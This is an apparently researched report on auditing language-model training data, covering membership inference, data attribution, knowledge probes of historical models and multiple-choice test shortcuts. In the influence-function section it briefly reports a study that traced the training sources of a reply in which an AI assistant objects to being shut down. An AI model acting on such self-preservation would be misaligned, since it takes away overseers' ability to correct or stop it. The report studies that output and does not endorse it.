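Most of these would be easier to accept if someone other than the developer controlled the machines. The software added modest overhead on a model with 2 billion parameters, increasing training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. Reflection's Beam is about 250 times larger, so the figures may not hold for the largest models.

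### Proofs that need no trust in the developer's machines

A zero-knowledge proof can replace some of these assumptions with mathematics. It lets a developer convince an auditor that a calculation was correct without revealing the private data used in it. In principle, a developer could commit to a corpus and prove that training on it produced the released model's weights, while keeping both the corpus and the weights secret.

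The obstacle is computing time. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier systems of this type. One of them, Kaizen, takes about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network from 2014. At that speed, a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years to prove. A related proof about privacy-protecting training took around 100 hours for a small image dataset. Liu and Sharma mention a system that needs less than a second per step, but for a network with only 10 million parameters.

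Liang and colleagues avoid that burden by having the developer prove how the finished model performs on test sequences instead, without revealing the weights. The developer must commit to the weights before the auditor chooses the sequences. For the operations that the prototype covers, generating a proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Verifying a proof takes less than half a second.

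The system is fast because it leaves out the training, and therefore the training data. An auditor could use it to get a certified measurement of how well a secret model predicts a particular text. But a good prediction doesn't prove that the model trained on the text, however reliable the measurement is.

### Membership inference on a closed model

When the corpus is secret, membership inference is the most obvious method to try. In the simplest version, the auditor measures the model's loss on a text, meaning how badly the model predicts it, and concludes that the text was in the training data if the loss is below some threshold. Better versions compare the loss with the values expected if the model had trained on the text and if it had not.

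Any such test can produce false positives and false negatives. Its false-positive rate is the chance that it reports a text as used when the developer never trained on it. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that nobody can establish this rate for a closed commercial model. To measure it, an auditor would have to train many copies of the model with the same procedure and the same data, minus the text, and count how often the test still reported the text as used. Outsiders don't know the data or the training procedure, and they couldn't afford the training even if they did.

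Researchers have tried several substitutes. The most common is to run the test on texts from after the model's cutoff date, which can't have been in its training data, and count the false alarms. But newer texts mention recent events, and their topics and style may have shifted, so they may be harder for the model to predict than older texts that were also absent from training. The test can then seem to detect training data when it is only distinguishing older texts from newer ones.

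A more careful version compares texts from just before and just after the cutoff. One team did this for OpenLLaMA, an open model with a cutoff of February 2023, using scientific papers from the months on either side. This removes most of the difference in style, but a cutoff is only the date of the newest data in the corpus. The developer may have collected the scientific papers a year earlier, in which case neither group was in the corpus. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its training data may include some text from after the official cutoff. The comparison also can't help with older texts, which are usually the ones in dispute.

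Another idea is to compare how well the model predicts a published text with how well it predicts versions that the author never released. To show the problem with this, Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list, and that "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter". Even if a developer removes every excerpt of the books from the corpus, the model will still predict the real text better than a version about Leo Osborne, because the corpus is full of reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan discussions about Harry Potter. The comparison would wrongly indicate that the model had been trained on the books. A correct comparison would need a world in which Rowling had published the other version and everyone had written about Leo Osborne instead.

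The same confusion has come up in court. Authors who sued OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT could summarise their books, but a model could learn to do that from encyclopedia articles about them. The difference between a book and writing about it matters less to an auditor of hazardous knowledge than to a rights holder. If the concern is whether the model had access to the information, a detailed discussion of a document may matter as much as the document itself.

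Zhang and colleagues are mainly concerned with proving that a text was in the training data. A developer claiming absence would instead want to present a negative result as evidence. Such a result means little unless the auditor knows how often the test detects texts that the model did see. Measuring that rate properly would require training copies of the model with the text included, which is just as impractical. It helps somewhat to run the test on texts that the model certainly saw, as a positive control. For a closed model, however, these tend to be famous texts with thousands of copies, and a test that detects the Gettysburg Address may miss an obscure paper that appeared once.

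### Evidence that can prove presence

Zhang and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence whose false-positive rate an auditor can bound or reasonably assume to be tiny. Two require preparation before the developer collects the data.

The cleanest method uses a canary, a meaningless random string that a publisher hides in a page. Suppose a news site draws a random 9-digit number and puts it in an article's page code, where only a crawler is likely to read it. Later, the site measures the model's loss on the real number and on other numbers it could have drawn. If the model never saw the real number, that number is no more likely than any other to have the lowest loss, and the chance that it ranks among the best *k* of *M* candidates is at most *k*/*M*. If it comes first among 1,000 candidates, the false-positive rate is at most 0.1%. No retraining is necessary, because the publisher chose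 the number at random. The bound fails if people start quoting the number elsewhere, so the string should carry no useful information.

A publisher can also watermark text that a language model helped to write. A secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the program that generates the text slightly favours green ones. A model trained on enough of this text learns this preference. In one example, a passage contained 28 green words where about 9 would be expected, which would happen by chance less than once in a trillion times. Zhang and colleagues report that the signal is detectable even if only 5% of the training text is watermarked.

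The third kind is verbatim extraction, in which the auditor gets the model to reproduce a long and unusual passage from a short prompt. A model is very unlikely to produce 50 particular tokens by luck, but Liu and colleagues' retrained models reproduced some 50-token passages even after every exact copy had been removed from the training data. Extraction is therefore good evidence that the passage reached the model in some form, perhaps as a near-copy or in pieces, but weaker evidence that one particular document was in the corpus. An auditor looking for leakage can usually accept this limitation, but a court deciding a copyright claim may not.

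All three methods can prove that a text was present, but not that it was absent. A model may show no preference for a canary, the string hidden in a page, because the developer excluded the page, a program stripped the string from it, or the model trained on the string once and didn't memorise it. The tokenizer, which holds the list of word pieces a model uses, can also contain traces of the data used to build it, but a missing trace doesn't prove absence either.

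### Why the weights alone can't settle it

Different datasets can produce practically the same model, so even a better test might not be able to determine from the weights whether the material was absent. In an ordinary training step, the program works out how each example in the batch would move the weights and applies the average, so two batches with the same average have the same effect. For example, an average of 5 could come from 5 and 5 or from 4 and 6, so the average alone doesn't show whether 6 was included.

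Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, turned this into a way for a developer to deny having trained on a disputed item. They start from a real training log, which lists the batches and the weights after each step. Wherever a batch contains the item, they try many batches without it and substitute the one whose effect on the weights would have been closest. Anyone can recompute each step from the forged log and get almost exactly the recorded weights, even though the item never appears in it.

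Kong and colleagues tested the method on two standard collections of small images. It produced valid forged logs for at least 98.8% of the training images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles. The forgeries worked against five membership-inference methods, including some designed to produce few false positives. They conclude that a membership-inference result is not sufficient evidence in court, because the developer can always raise a reasonable doubt.

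The argument also works against the developer. A log that reproduces the weights without the disputed text does not prove that the developer left the text out, because the developer may have forged the log. An outsider who has only the weights and a log written afterwards can't tell whether the developer is honest.

It is uncertain how far this extends to language models. Kong and colleagues used small image classifiers and removed one image at a time. A handwritten 7 is easy to replace because thousands of others look much like it. Their method failed for unusual images, and they proved that it must for one simple class of models. A collection of papers on enhancing pathogens would be unusual in most corpora, and finding ordinary documents that moved the weights in the same way at every step could be impossible. The objection is therefore stronger against a claim that a single ordinary document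 was absent than against a claim that a whole body of specialised information was absent.

The forgery also relies on the developer being able to search for replacement batches after training and on the auditor tolerating small differences when recomputing a step. A record like the one Liu and Sharma propose should prevent both, because the software signs each entry during the run and a repeated step has to reproduce the optimizer state exactly. But nobody can create such a record after training, so a developer who expects to defend an absence claim has to start keeping it before the first step.

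## Using data attribution to find leftovers and test causes

Data attribution estimates how much individual training documents contributed to a model's output. It ranks only documents that were in the training data, so it can't identify a missing one or confirm that a filter removed everything. It is useful when a model gives an answer it should not be able to give. An auditor can then look for the documents behind the answer and estimate how the answer would change if the developer removed them.

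The most direct way to test a document's effect is leave-out retraining: remove the document, retrain the model and compare the outputs. Testing each document in a corpus of a billion this way would take a billion training runs. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, use one trained model to estimate how removing a document would change the outputs.

### How an influence function works

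One way to attribute an output to a document is to estimate how the output would change if that document had slightly less weight in training. Training adjusts the parameters, θ, to make the total loss over all documents as small as possible. The gradient of a document's loss, *g*, lists how quickly that loss rises as each parameter increases. At the minimum, the gradients of all the documents add up to zero, because otherwise a small change to θ would reduce the total loss further.

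Now reduce the weight of document *i* by a small amount ε. At the old parameters, the gradients add up to −ε*g*ᵢ instead of zero, so the parameters have to move until the total is zero again. The Hessian, *H*, describes how quickly the total gradient changes as the parameters move. Its inverse, *H*⁻¹, converts a leftover gradient into the movement that cancels it, which here is ε*H*⁻¹*g*ᵢ. If *q* is the gradient of the output, meaning how much the output changes as each parameter increases, then

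change in output ≈ ε × *q*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*g*ᵢ.

Setting ε to 1 gives the estimate for removing the document completely.

A model with one parameter can show how good the estimate is. The model predicts *y* as θ*x*, and its loss is half the squared error. With the training points (1, 3), (1, 1), (2, 5) and (2, 3), the best θ is 2, so the model predicts 20 for *x* = 10. The Hessian is the sum of the squared *x* values, 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 10, and *q* is also 10. For the point (1, 3), the model predicts 2, which is too low by 1, so *g* is −1. The estimated change in the prediction from removing this point is therefore 10 × (1/10) × (−1) = −1.

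| Points removed | Estimated prediction | Prediction after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 3) | 19 | 18.9 |
| (2, 5) | 18 | 16.7 |
| Both | 17 | 14.0 |

The estimates rank the removals correctly but understate the larger changes, because the formula uses the Hessian of the full dataset. Removing both points halves the Hessian from 10 to 5.

### Why large models need approximations

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters, so for a model with a billion parameters it has a billion billion entries, or about two million terabytes at two bytes each. The auditor also needs a gradient for every candidate document, and each gradient is as long as the list of parameters. The formula assumes that training reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss, but developers usually stop training large models before they reach a minimum, and the loss of a large model is much less regular in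 shape.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. The largest models studied this way before were image models with 300 million. Their method, EK-FAC, approximates the Hessian of each layer as a product of much smaller matrices. They used it to find the training passages that most influenced a reply in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 passages all shared short phrases with the reply. For the largest model, the top 20 included a scene with a lonely ship's computer and a story of a man close to death in a desert. A keyword search would probably have missed both, because they shared little wording with the reply.

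Grosse and colleagues could search only a fraction of the pretraining corpus. Others compressed the gradients to make larger searches possible. *TRAK* (2023) multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers, and averages the results over several trained models. But *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) shows that the method may fail to identify influential documents if the list is too short.

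Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, applied data attribution to a model with 8 billion parameters, searching an entire corpus of 160 billion tokens. Their method, TrackStar, stores 65,536 numbers for each of 365 million passages, about 48 terabytes at two bytes per number. They also showed why an auditor should test a method on a realistic amount of text. They scored each method by how high it ranked a sentence stating a given fact, with 1 meaning always first. Another method, TRAK, scored 0.401 when it ranked the sentence against about 300 others, but 0.001 against 19.6 million.

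### How well the estimates match retraining

To test an attribution method, researchers retrain the model many times, each time leaving out a different random subset of the training data, and compare the results with the method's predictions. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual results. A score of 1 means the method ranked the results correctly, and 0 means its ranking was unrelated to the actual one.

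Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) compared four methods in *Bergson*, an open-source attribution library, using 400 retrained copies of GPT-2. Each copy was fine-tuned, not pretrained from scratch.

| Method | What it calculates | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MAGIC | The exact effect of a tiny change in each document's weight, through every training step | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | An approximation of this, with training divided into a few segments | 0.39 |
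| EK-FAC | The influence formula, applied to the final model | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | The influence formula with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

MAGIC is much more accurate than the other methods. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) reports a score of 0.97 for a fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter model when 1% of the data was removed, while EK-FAC and TRAK did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions became less accurate when as much as 20% was removed, for the same reason as in the regression example. The method also predicts how one particular training run would have gone, with the same starting weights and document order. A new run with different random choices would vary for reasons unrelated to the removed text.

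The main obstacle to using MAGIC in an audit is the amount of computing it needs. Tracing one output takes three to five times as much computing as training the model, which is feasible for a short fine-tuning run but hardly for pretraining a large model. The method also needs a record of the model's state during training, and many developers release only the final weights. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the computing needed to trace many outputs by combining several in each backward pass through training. The largest language model they tested had 92 million parameters.

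Methods that need less compute have also improved. Many of the methods that follow a model through training assume a simple update rule, but most developers use AdamW, which scales each parameter's update according to its past gradients. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) corrected for this scaling. Across several training settings, the correlation between predicted effects and retraining results rose from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84 for GPT-2, and from 0.16–0.33 to 0.28–0.67 for Llama 3.2-1B. These figures are for omitting a document from a single training step, so they aren't comparable with the scores in the table.

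In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) define a document's influence as how much closer it moves the model to its final weights, so the measure isn't tied to any particular output. They applied it to 18 configurations of the Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and found that literature contributed more early in training, while science and technology contributed more later. This might help an auditor decide which part of a training run to examine first for leftover science, but it can't show which document the model learned a particular fact from.

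### Matching text is not the same as finding a cause

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches trillions of training tokens for text that matches a model's output, but it does not estimate what caused the output. It uses the same kind of index as infini-gram to find the longest stretches of an answer that occur word for word in the training data. It then ranks the documents containing them with BM25, a standard formula that scores documents by the words they share with a query.

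A match proves that the text was in the corpus, which may be enough to refute an absence claim. But the match doesn't show that the model would have answered differently without that document. The tool can also miss a reworded source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code and found that renaming variables broke long matches into short fragments. Many documents shared those fragments, so the true source no longer ranked first.

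Chang and colleagues found that BM25 was better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, but worse at finding passages that affect the model's answer. They measured that effect by training the model for one more step on each passage and checking whether the correct answer became more probable. An auditor should use both methods, because a passage that a filter was meant to remove can have little effect on the model, and a passage can affect the answer without stating it.

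### The audit loop

An auditor who has the corpus and the weights can combine these methods as follows:

1. Find an answer that the model should not know. Ask for it in several wordings, and check that the model does clearly better than guessing.
2. Rank the likely sources, first with a text search and then with an influence method.
3. Read the top-ranked documents, mixed with random ones. Note whether each states the answer, gives part of it or merely uses similar words.
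4. Repair the filter so that it catches the kind of document it missed, and run it over the whole corpus again.
5. Retrain a small model on the repaired corpus. Train another with the same amount of text removed at random.
6. Test both models with new questions, because the old ones helped to select the documents.

The small model has to be large enough to learn the answer from the unrepaired corpus. Otherwise, its failure after the repair is not evidence about the filter.

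Quirke and colleagues tried the ranking and retraining steps on hazardous biology. They took the strongly filtered 7-billion-parameter model from *Deep Ignorance* and trained it further on 130 million tokens, 85% of them from a collection of hazard-related text. They then used MAGIC to score each token by its contribution to the model's answers on a biosecurity test. Repeating the training without the top-scoring 10% of tokens raised the loss on the test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when a random 10% was removed. The ranking clearly identified text that mattered, but most of the added text was already relevant, and finding a few leftover documents among billions would be much harder.

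Attribution can also find harmful examples that a general classifier misses. In one setting of *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, removing the 30 examples that attribution ranked highest made the retrained model safer than removing 30 chosen by a classifier.

### When many documents teach the same thing

If fifty documents state a fact, removing any one of them may change almost nothing. In the regression example, replacing each of the four points with fifty copies leaves the prediction at 20 but reduces the estimated effect of removing one copy of (1, 3) from 1 to 0.02. That estimate is correct, but an auditor looking for large effects would overlook all fifty copies.

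In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function, so that they knew which documents taught each fact. With one document per fact, TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. With fifty documents per fact, its top fifty included fewer than 10% of them. The corresponding figures for EK-FAC were 70% and 45%. Adding documents that imitated the question's wording but contained no answer reduced TRAK's success to almost zero.

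Yu and colleagues traced part of the problem to the gradients. Once a model predicts a word confidently, that word's gradient is close to zero, so the most informative words in a well-learned document hardly affect its score. They corrected for the model's confidence and scored each document by its ten most influential tokens instead of all of them. Success rates rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. On a separate set of real facts, they removed the top-ranked documents and retrained the model. Its accuracy fell by up to 46% with the improved EK-FAC, compared with 30% for the original.

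Removing whole documents may also work less well than suppressing individual tokens. *IF-GUIDE* (2025), discussed in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), traced a small model's toxic output to its training data. Dropping the top-ranked 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half of all documents reduced it by a third, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Suppressing about 2% of tokens during training, along with their immediate neighbours, made the output 4 to 10 times less toxic with little loss of fluency.

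### When permitted text supplies the answer

Sometimes no leftover document states the answer. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained a model on Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts, such as which country has Warsaw as its capital. It got about 660 right. For each of those, they removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both the subject and the answer, along with sentences that mentioned only one of the two if that name was not very common. They then trained a new model on the remaining text, and it got only 261 of those facts wrong. It also got some facts right that the first model had missed, so overall accuracy fell by just 3.2 percentage points.

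The filter may have missed some sentences that used unfamiliar names. But the model could also have guessed from associations, and the influence scores suggest that it often did. Among the ten sentences that one influence method ranked highest for each fact, only 19% mentioned both the subject and the answer, while 66% mentioned just one of them. A model that has often seen "Paris" near French names can pick France as the answer without reading that Paris is its capital. The methods did better on some kinds of grammar, where up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained the relevant construction.

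Indirect evidence can affect what a model learns even when no single sentence looks relevant. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied 15 grammatical patterns in models with 67 million parameters. For each pattern, the researchers ranked the training sentences by influence, set aside those that contained the pattern, and removed the top 60,000 of the rest. After retraining, accuracy fell by a median of 12 percentage points more than it did when they removed similar sentences at random. Learning grammar may depend more on indirect evidence than learning facts does, but *Connecting the Dots* showed that a model can also work out a city's identity from distances scattered across its training data.

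If the small model still gives the answer after being retrained without the top-ranked documents, the auditor should next remove everything on the subject that a broad search can find and retrain the model again. If the answer then disappears, the ranking had probably missed some of its sources. If it remains, the model may be inferring it from text that the filter was never meant to remove. Widening the filter to catch that text could also remove much ordinary knowledge from the model. The developer could instead keep the filter unchanged and claim only that the information was absent from the corpus, not that the model cannot infer it.

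## Probing a finished model for gaps

Data attribution starts from an answer that the model should not be able to give. More often, the auditor asks about the missing material and the model fails to answer correctly. That failure is harder to interpret because a badly worded question, a small model, or training to decline such questions can also cause it.

### Questions, fill-in answers and surprise

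The simplest probe is a direct question. It works on any model, but the model has to parse the question and generate the answer in words. A fill-in test is easier to pass. The auditor writes several possible answers, calculates the probability the model assigns to each after the question, and counts the most probable as the model's answer.

A third probe measures surprise, meaning how badly the model predicts a statement of the fact. The model gives each token of the statement a probability, and the auditor adds up the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities to get the total loss. Then

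surprise in bits per byte = total loss / (ln 2 × length in bytes).

Dividing by ln 2 converts the loss to bits. Dividing by the number of bytes (in English, roughly one per character) allows comparison between models that split text into tokens differently. Suppose a model has a total loss of 50 on one 60-byte sentence and 67 on another of the same length. The results are 50/(0.693 × 60) = 1.20 and 67/(0.693 × 60) = 1.61 bits per byte. This small difference means that the model gave the second sentence a probability about 24 million times lower.

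Fill-in tests and surprise both require the model's probabilities, which an auditor who sees only answers doesn't have. The choice of probe can also change which model scores higher. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent English-language contexts from 1831 to 1930. Models pretrained only on historical text did best when the test scored the likelihood of given answers, but commercial models did much better when the models had to write their own answers. An auditor who relied on written answers alone would have underrated the historical models.

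### Positive controls

A failed answer is evidence of a gap only if the model passes a positive control, a question of the same form and similar difficulty about something it certainly saw.

*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) includes a control of this kind. The researchers made 26 models, one for each year from 1999 to 2024, and tried to keep later knowledge out of each. They gave every model the same twelve texts to complete. Six listed recent US presidents and stopped before the next name. The other six described a major event, such as the SARS outbreak of 2003, and stopped before the key word.

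The models correctly completed 76 of 80 texts when the event fell before the model's cutoff, and none of 76 when it fell after. For presidents, the figures were 67 of 83 and none of 73. Because the models could do the task for earlier events, their failures on later ones are good evidence that those events did not leak into the training data. But six famous events are a small sample, and a model could still have read about many minor events from after its cutoff.

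The presidents also show that a single failure can mislead. Every model from 2015 onwards named George W. Bush as the president who took office in 2009, although these models had certainly read about Barack Obama and the models for 2010 to 2014 had named him correctly. A lucky guess can mislead in the other direction. The 2018 model predicted that Donald Trump would win in 2020, and if he had won, an auditor might have mistaken the guess for leakage.

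### Talkie-1930 and TypewriterLM

Trying these probes on a model with a known gap helps show how well they work. Models trained only on old books and newspapers come close to having one, because their makers intend them to contain no information about events after a certain date, and anyone can look up those events.

The largest of these is Talkie-1930, which has 13 billion parameters. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) report training it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They used a classifier to find and remove documents containing anachronistic phrases.

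*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. Its 54 billion training tokens came almost entirely from books in Harvard's libraries. The researchers also tried to keep modern knowledge out of post-training. Every answer in their training examples could use only words from the old document it came from, plus a short list of function words such as "the". They made one version with about 1,000 examples, called LIMA, and another with 288,000, called Self-Instruct.

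Luo and colleagues tested both models and three smaller historical ones on HISTORY-EVENT, a set of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 taken from Wikipedia's timelines. Events before a model's cutoff are permitted, meaning the model may know about them, and later ones are forbidden.

### What the surprise curves show

For the surprise probe, Luo and colleagues gave each model descriptions of events with their years, and averaged its surprise by decade. The historical models' surprise began to rise around their cutoffs and stayed higher afterwards. The base version of Talkie, before any post-training, averaged 1.14 bits per byte on permitted events and 1.61 on forbidden ones. The base version of TypewriterLM averaged 1.24 and 1.60. Surprise stayed roughly flat for Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model that had probably read about nearly all the events.

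Levine and colleagues found a similar pattern for Talkie with nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times*. Surprise increased after the cutoff, especially for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The slow initial rise could mean that some knowledge of the 1930s and 1940s had leaked into the corpus, or that those decades resembled the 1920s closely enough for the model to predict descriptions of them fairly well.

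Unfamiliar words raise a model's surprise, as unfamiliar facts do. A sentence about television will have high surprise for a model trained on text up to 1913, whatever event it describes. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) measured the effect of vocabulary separately by placing words from the period and words from after 1918 in matching sentences, using models trained on Polish text published up to 1918. For the largest model, surprise was about 3.1 bits per byte higher on the later words than on the period words. Two modern Polish models showed no such gap.

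Surprise curves are therefore good evidence that a model learned mostly from old text, but an average over hundreds of events can easily hide a few leaked ones. Comparing one model's surprise at different events is also safer than comparing two models' surprise at the same event. The LIMA version of TypewriterLM had a surprise of 1.96 for permitted events and the Self-Instruct version had 1.23, even though both had the same pretraining and recalled similar numbers of events in a looser test.

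### What the models could recall

For the recall probe, Luo and colleagues described an event and asked the model whether it knew of the event and, if so, what it was and in which year it took place. They excluded 196 events whose descriptions contained a year, as well as events that a modern model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, could not answer correctly, which left 1,744. The second exclusion confirmed that the remaining questions were answerable, but it also favoured events that modern models recall well.

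Gemini then graded the historical models' answers. The strict standard required the correct year and at least one correct detail not in the question. The relaxed standard required only the detail.

| Model | Cutoff | Permitted events, strict | Permitted events, relaxed | Forbidden events, strict | Forbidden events, relaxed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
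| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| GPT-1900, instruction-tuned | 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM, base | 1913 | 0.9% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, LIMA | 1913 | 3.6% | 20.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| TypewriterLM, Self-Instruct | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Talkie-1930, base | 1930 | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Talkie-1930, instruction-tuned | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

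TimeCapsuleLLM recalled no forbidden events, but it also recalled no permitted ones under the strict standard, so its perfect score is not evidence of a clean corpus. Surprise is more informative for a model this weak. It rose from 1.65 to 1.96 bits per byte after the cutoff, which suggests the model learned something about its own period.

The two rows for Talkie show that a base model can contain much more knowledge than appears in its answers. Instruction tuning raised strict recall of permitted events from 2.9% to 34.5%. Some of the increase could be new knowledge, because Levine and colleagues tuned the model partly on old encyclopedias and on conversations with Claude. But the base model already predicted descriptions of permitted events better than the tuned one did (a surprise of 1.14, compared with 1.32). The base model therefore probably contained most of the facts already, and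 tuning made it better at answering questions. An auditor who questioned only the base model and found no forbidden events would have very little evidence that the model lacked them.

A low rate of forbidden recall also has to be set against the rate for permitted events. The Self-Instruct version of TypewriterLM recalled 6.2% of permitted events and 0.1% of forbidden ones. It had presumably read about most of the permitted events, so it could recall only about one in sixteen of the events it had seen. If forbidden events are equally easy to recall once they are in the corpus, then the share of forbidden events that it had read about is roughly

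0.1% / 6.2% ≈ 1.6%.

That would be about 19 of the 1,168 forbidden events, although the model recalled only one. Because the estimate is based on a single event, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 8%. Leaked events are probably harder to recall than permitted ones because they appear in fewer documents, which would make the share higher.

The same calculation understates Talkie's exposure. Talkie recalled none of 1,025 forbidden events, so by the rule of three its true recall rate is probably below 0.3%. Dividing by 34.5% gives an exposure below 1%. Yet Levine and colleagues report that Talkie knows some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The strict standard counts a correct detail with the wrong year as a failure, so it would miss this kind of partial knowledge. Talkie's answers also vary between runs. In an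 earlier run of the HISTORY-EVENT questions, it said that the New Deal began in 1933.

### How later facts got in

An earlier 7-billion-parameter version of Talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws, though it got some of their dates wrong. Levine and colleagues attribute leaks like this to misdated modern documents and to old books with modern introductions or footnotes. They also warn that newer software for converting scanned pages to text, though it makes fewer errors than older programs, sometimes inserts modern facts.

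Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to likely sources. One leak was the statement that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and the other, from an earlier version of the model, was a description of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Both facts appear in long-running serials, *Mineral Resources of the United States* (begun in 1882) and the *Journal of the House of Representatives* (begun in 1789). The library's main date for a single book is the year of printing, but for a serial it can be the year the series started, so a volume from the 1960s could pass a filter for text published by 1913.

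Neither trace proves that the serial was the cause, and the model's date for the Czechoslovak republic differs from the one in the suggested source. But the dating error affects every long-running serial in the collection, so it is worth correcting even if it doesn't explain these two answers. Luo and colleagues have not found a source for another leaked fact, the founding of the International Labour Organization in 1919.

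Kocur had similar trouble with dates in the Polish corpus. The catalogue's date field failed to flag 13 scans from a lending collection of modern editions. Another library listed literary works under the period of the original, so translations of Proust from the late 1930s got through. Searching for late dates in the text also produced false alarms. A transcription program had misread "1289" in an old encyclopedia as "1989", and a newspaper from 1908 mentioned a loan that would run until 1968.

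### Shortcuts in multiple-choice tests

Multiple-choice questions are easy to grade, so researchers often use them to test for hazardous knowledge. The usual test in biology is WMDP-Bio, the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP. Random guessing would score 25%, but *Deep Ignorance* reports that always picking the longest option scores 46%. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) puts that figure at 42%, and reports that "All of the above" and "Both A and B" are usually correct when they appear.

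Estimates of how much a model knows depend heavily on the assumed guessing rate. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest with success rate *g*, its score is *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*. The unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* scored 52.8%. That score would mean it knew 37% of the answers if it guessed the rest at random, but only about 13% if it picked the longest option whenever it didn't know.

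The *Deep Ignorance* team made two versions of the test that are harder to pass using shortcuts. For the first, they showed three language models only the answer options, without the questions, and the models still scored between 50% and 55%. All three were right on 405 questions, compared with about 20 expected from independent random guessing. The team removed those 405 and kept the other 868. The unfiltered model scored 73% on the removed questions and 43% on the rest.

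Some of the removed questions may have tested real knowledge, because a model that knows biology can sometimes reject an option as false without seeing the question. The shorter test is harder to pass by tricks, but it may also leave out some of the easier facts.

The second version is a fill-in test with 1,076 questions. It scores each answer by its probability, without showing the model the other options, and corrects for length because every extra token makes an answer less probable. Suppose a 4-token answer has a log probability of −8 and a 10-token answer has −15. The short answer is more probable overall, but the long one scores higher per token (−1.5 compared with −2), so the long one is selected. This version leaves out 197 questions that make sense only when the options appear together, such as those with "All of the above". The correction may favour long answers, since the later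 words of a long phrase are often easy to predict, so it would be useful to report how often the correct answer is the longest in this version too.

A model can also score badly because it has seen few multiple-choice questions, especially if a filter has removed exam questions along with the target material. To check this, the team further trained a filtered model and the unfiltered one on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice examples from other subjects. Both improved by about 2 percentage points on the 868 questions, and the filtered model remained well behind, so unfamiliarity with the format was not the main reason for its lower score.

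### Traces in the tokenizer and the weights

An auditor can find some evidence of gaps without prompting the model. Before training a model, developers build its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The most common method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token until the vocabulary reaches a set size. A string that is common in the tokenizer's training text can get its own token. If the developers then train the model on different text, that token may hardly ever appear in the model's training data.

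In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) use a model's weights to find these under-trained tokens. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the model. In many models, the embedding changes noticeably only when the token appears in the training text, and otherwise stays small or shrinks towards zero, so they look for unusually small embeddings. In models that use the same embeddings for reading and writing tokens, they instead look for embeddings that resemble those of tokens known to be unused. They then ask the model to repeat each suspicious token, and count it as confirmed as under-trained if the model gives it a probability below 1%.

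OLMo v1.7 has public training data, so it could be used to check the method. The size of a token's embedding closely tracked how often the token occurred in training. OLMo had 178 confirmed under-trained tokens, while GPT-NeoX, which uses nearly the same tokenizer, had only 10. This is probably because GPT-NeoX, unlike OLMo, was trained on the same dataset as the tokenizer.

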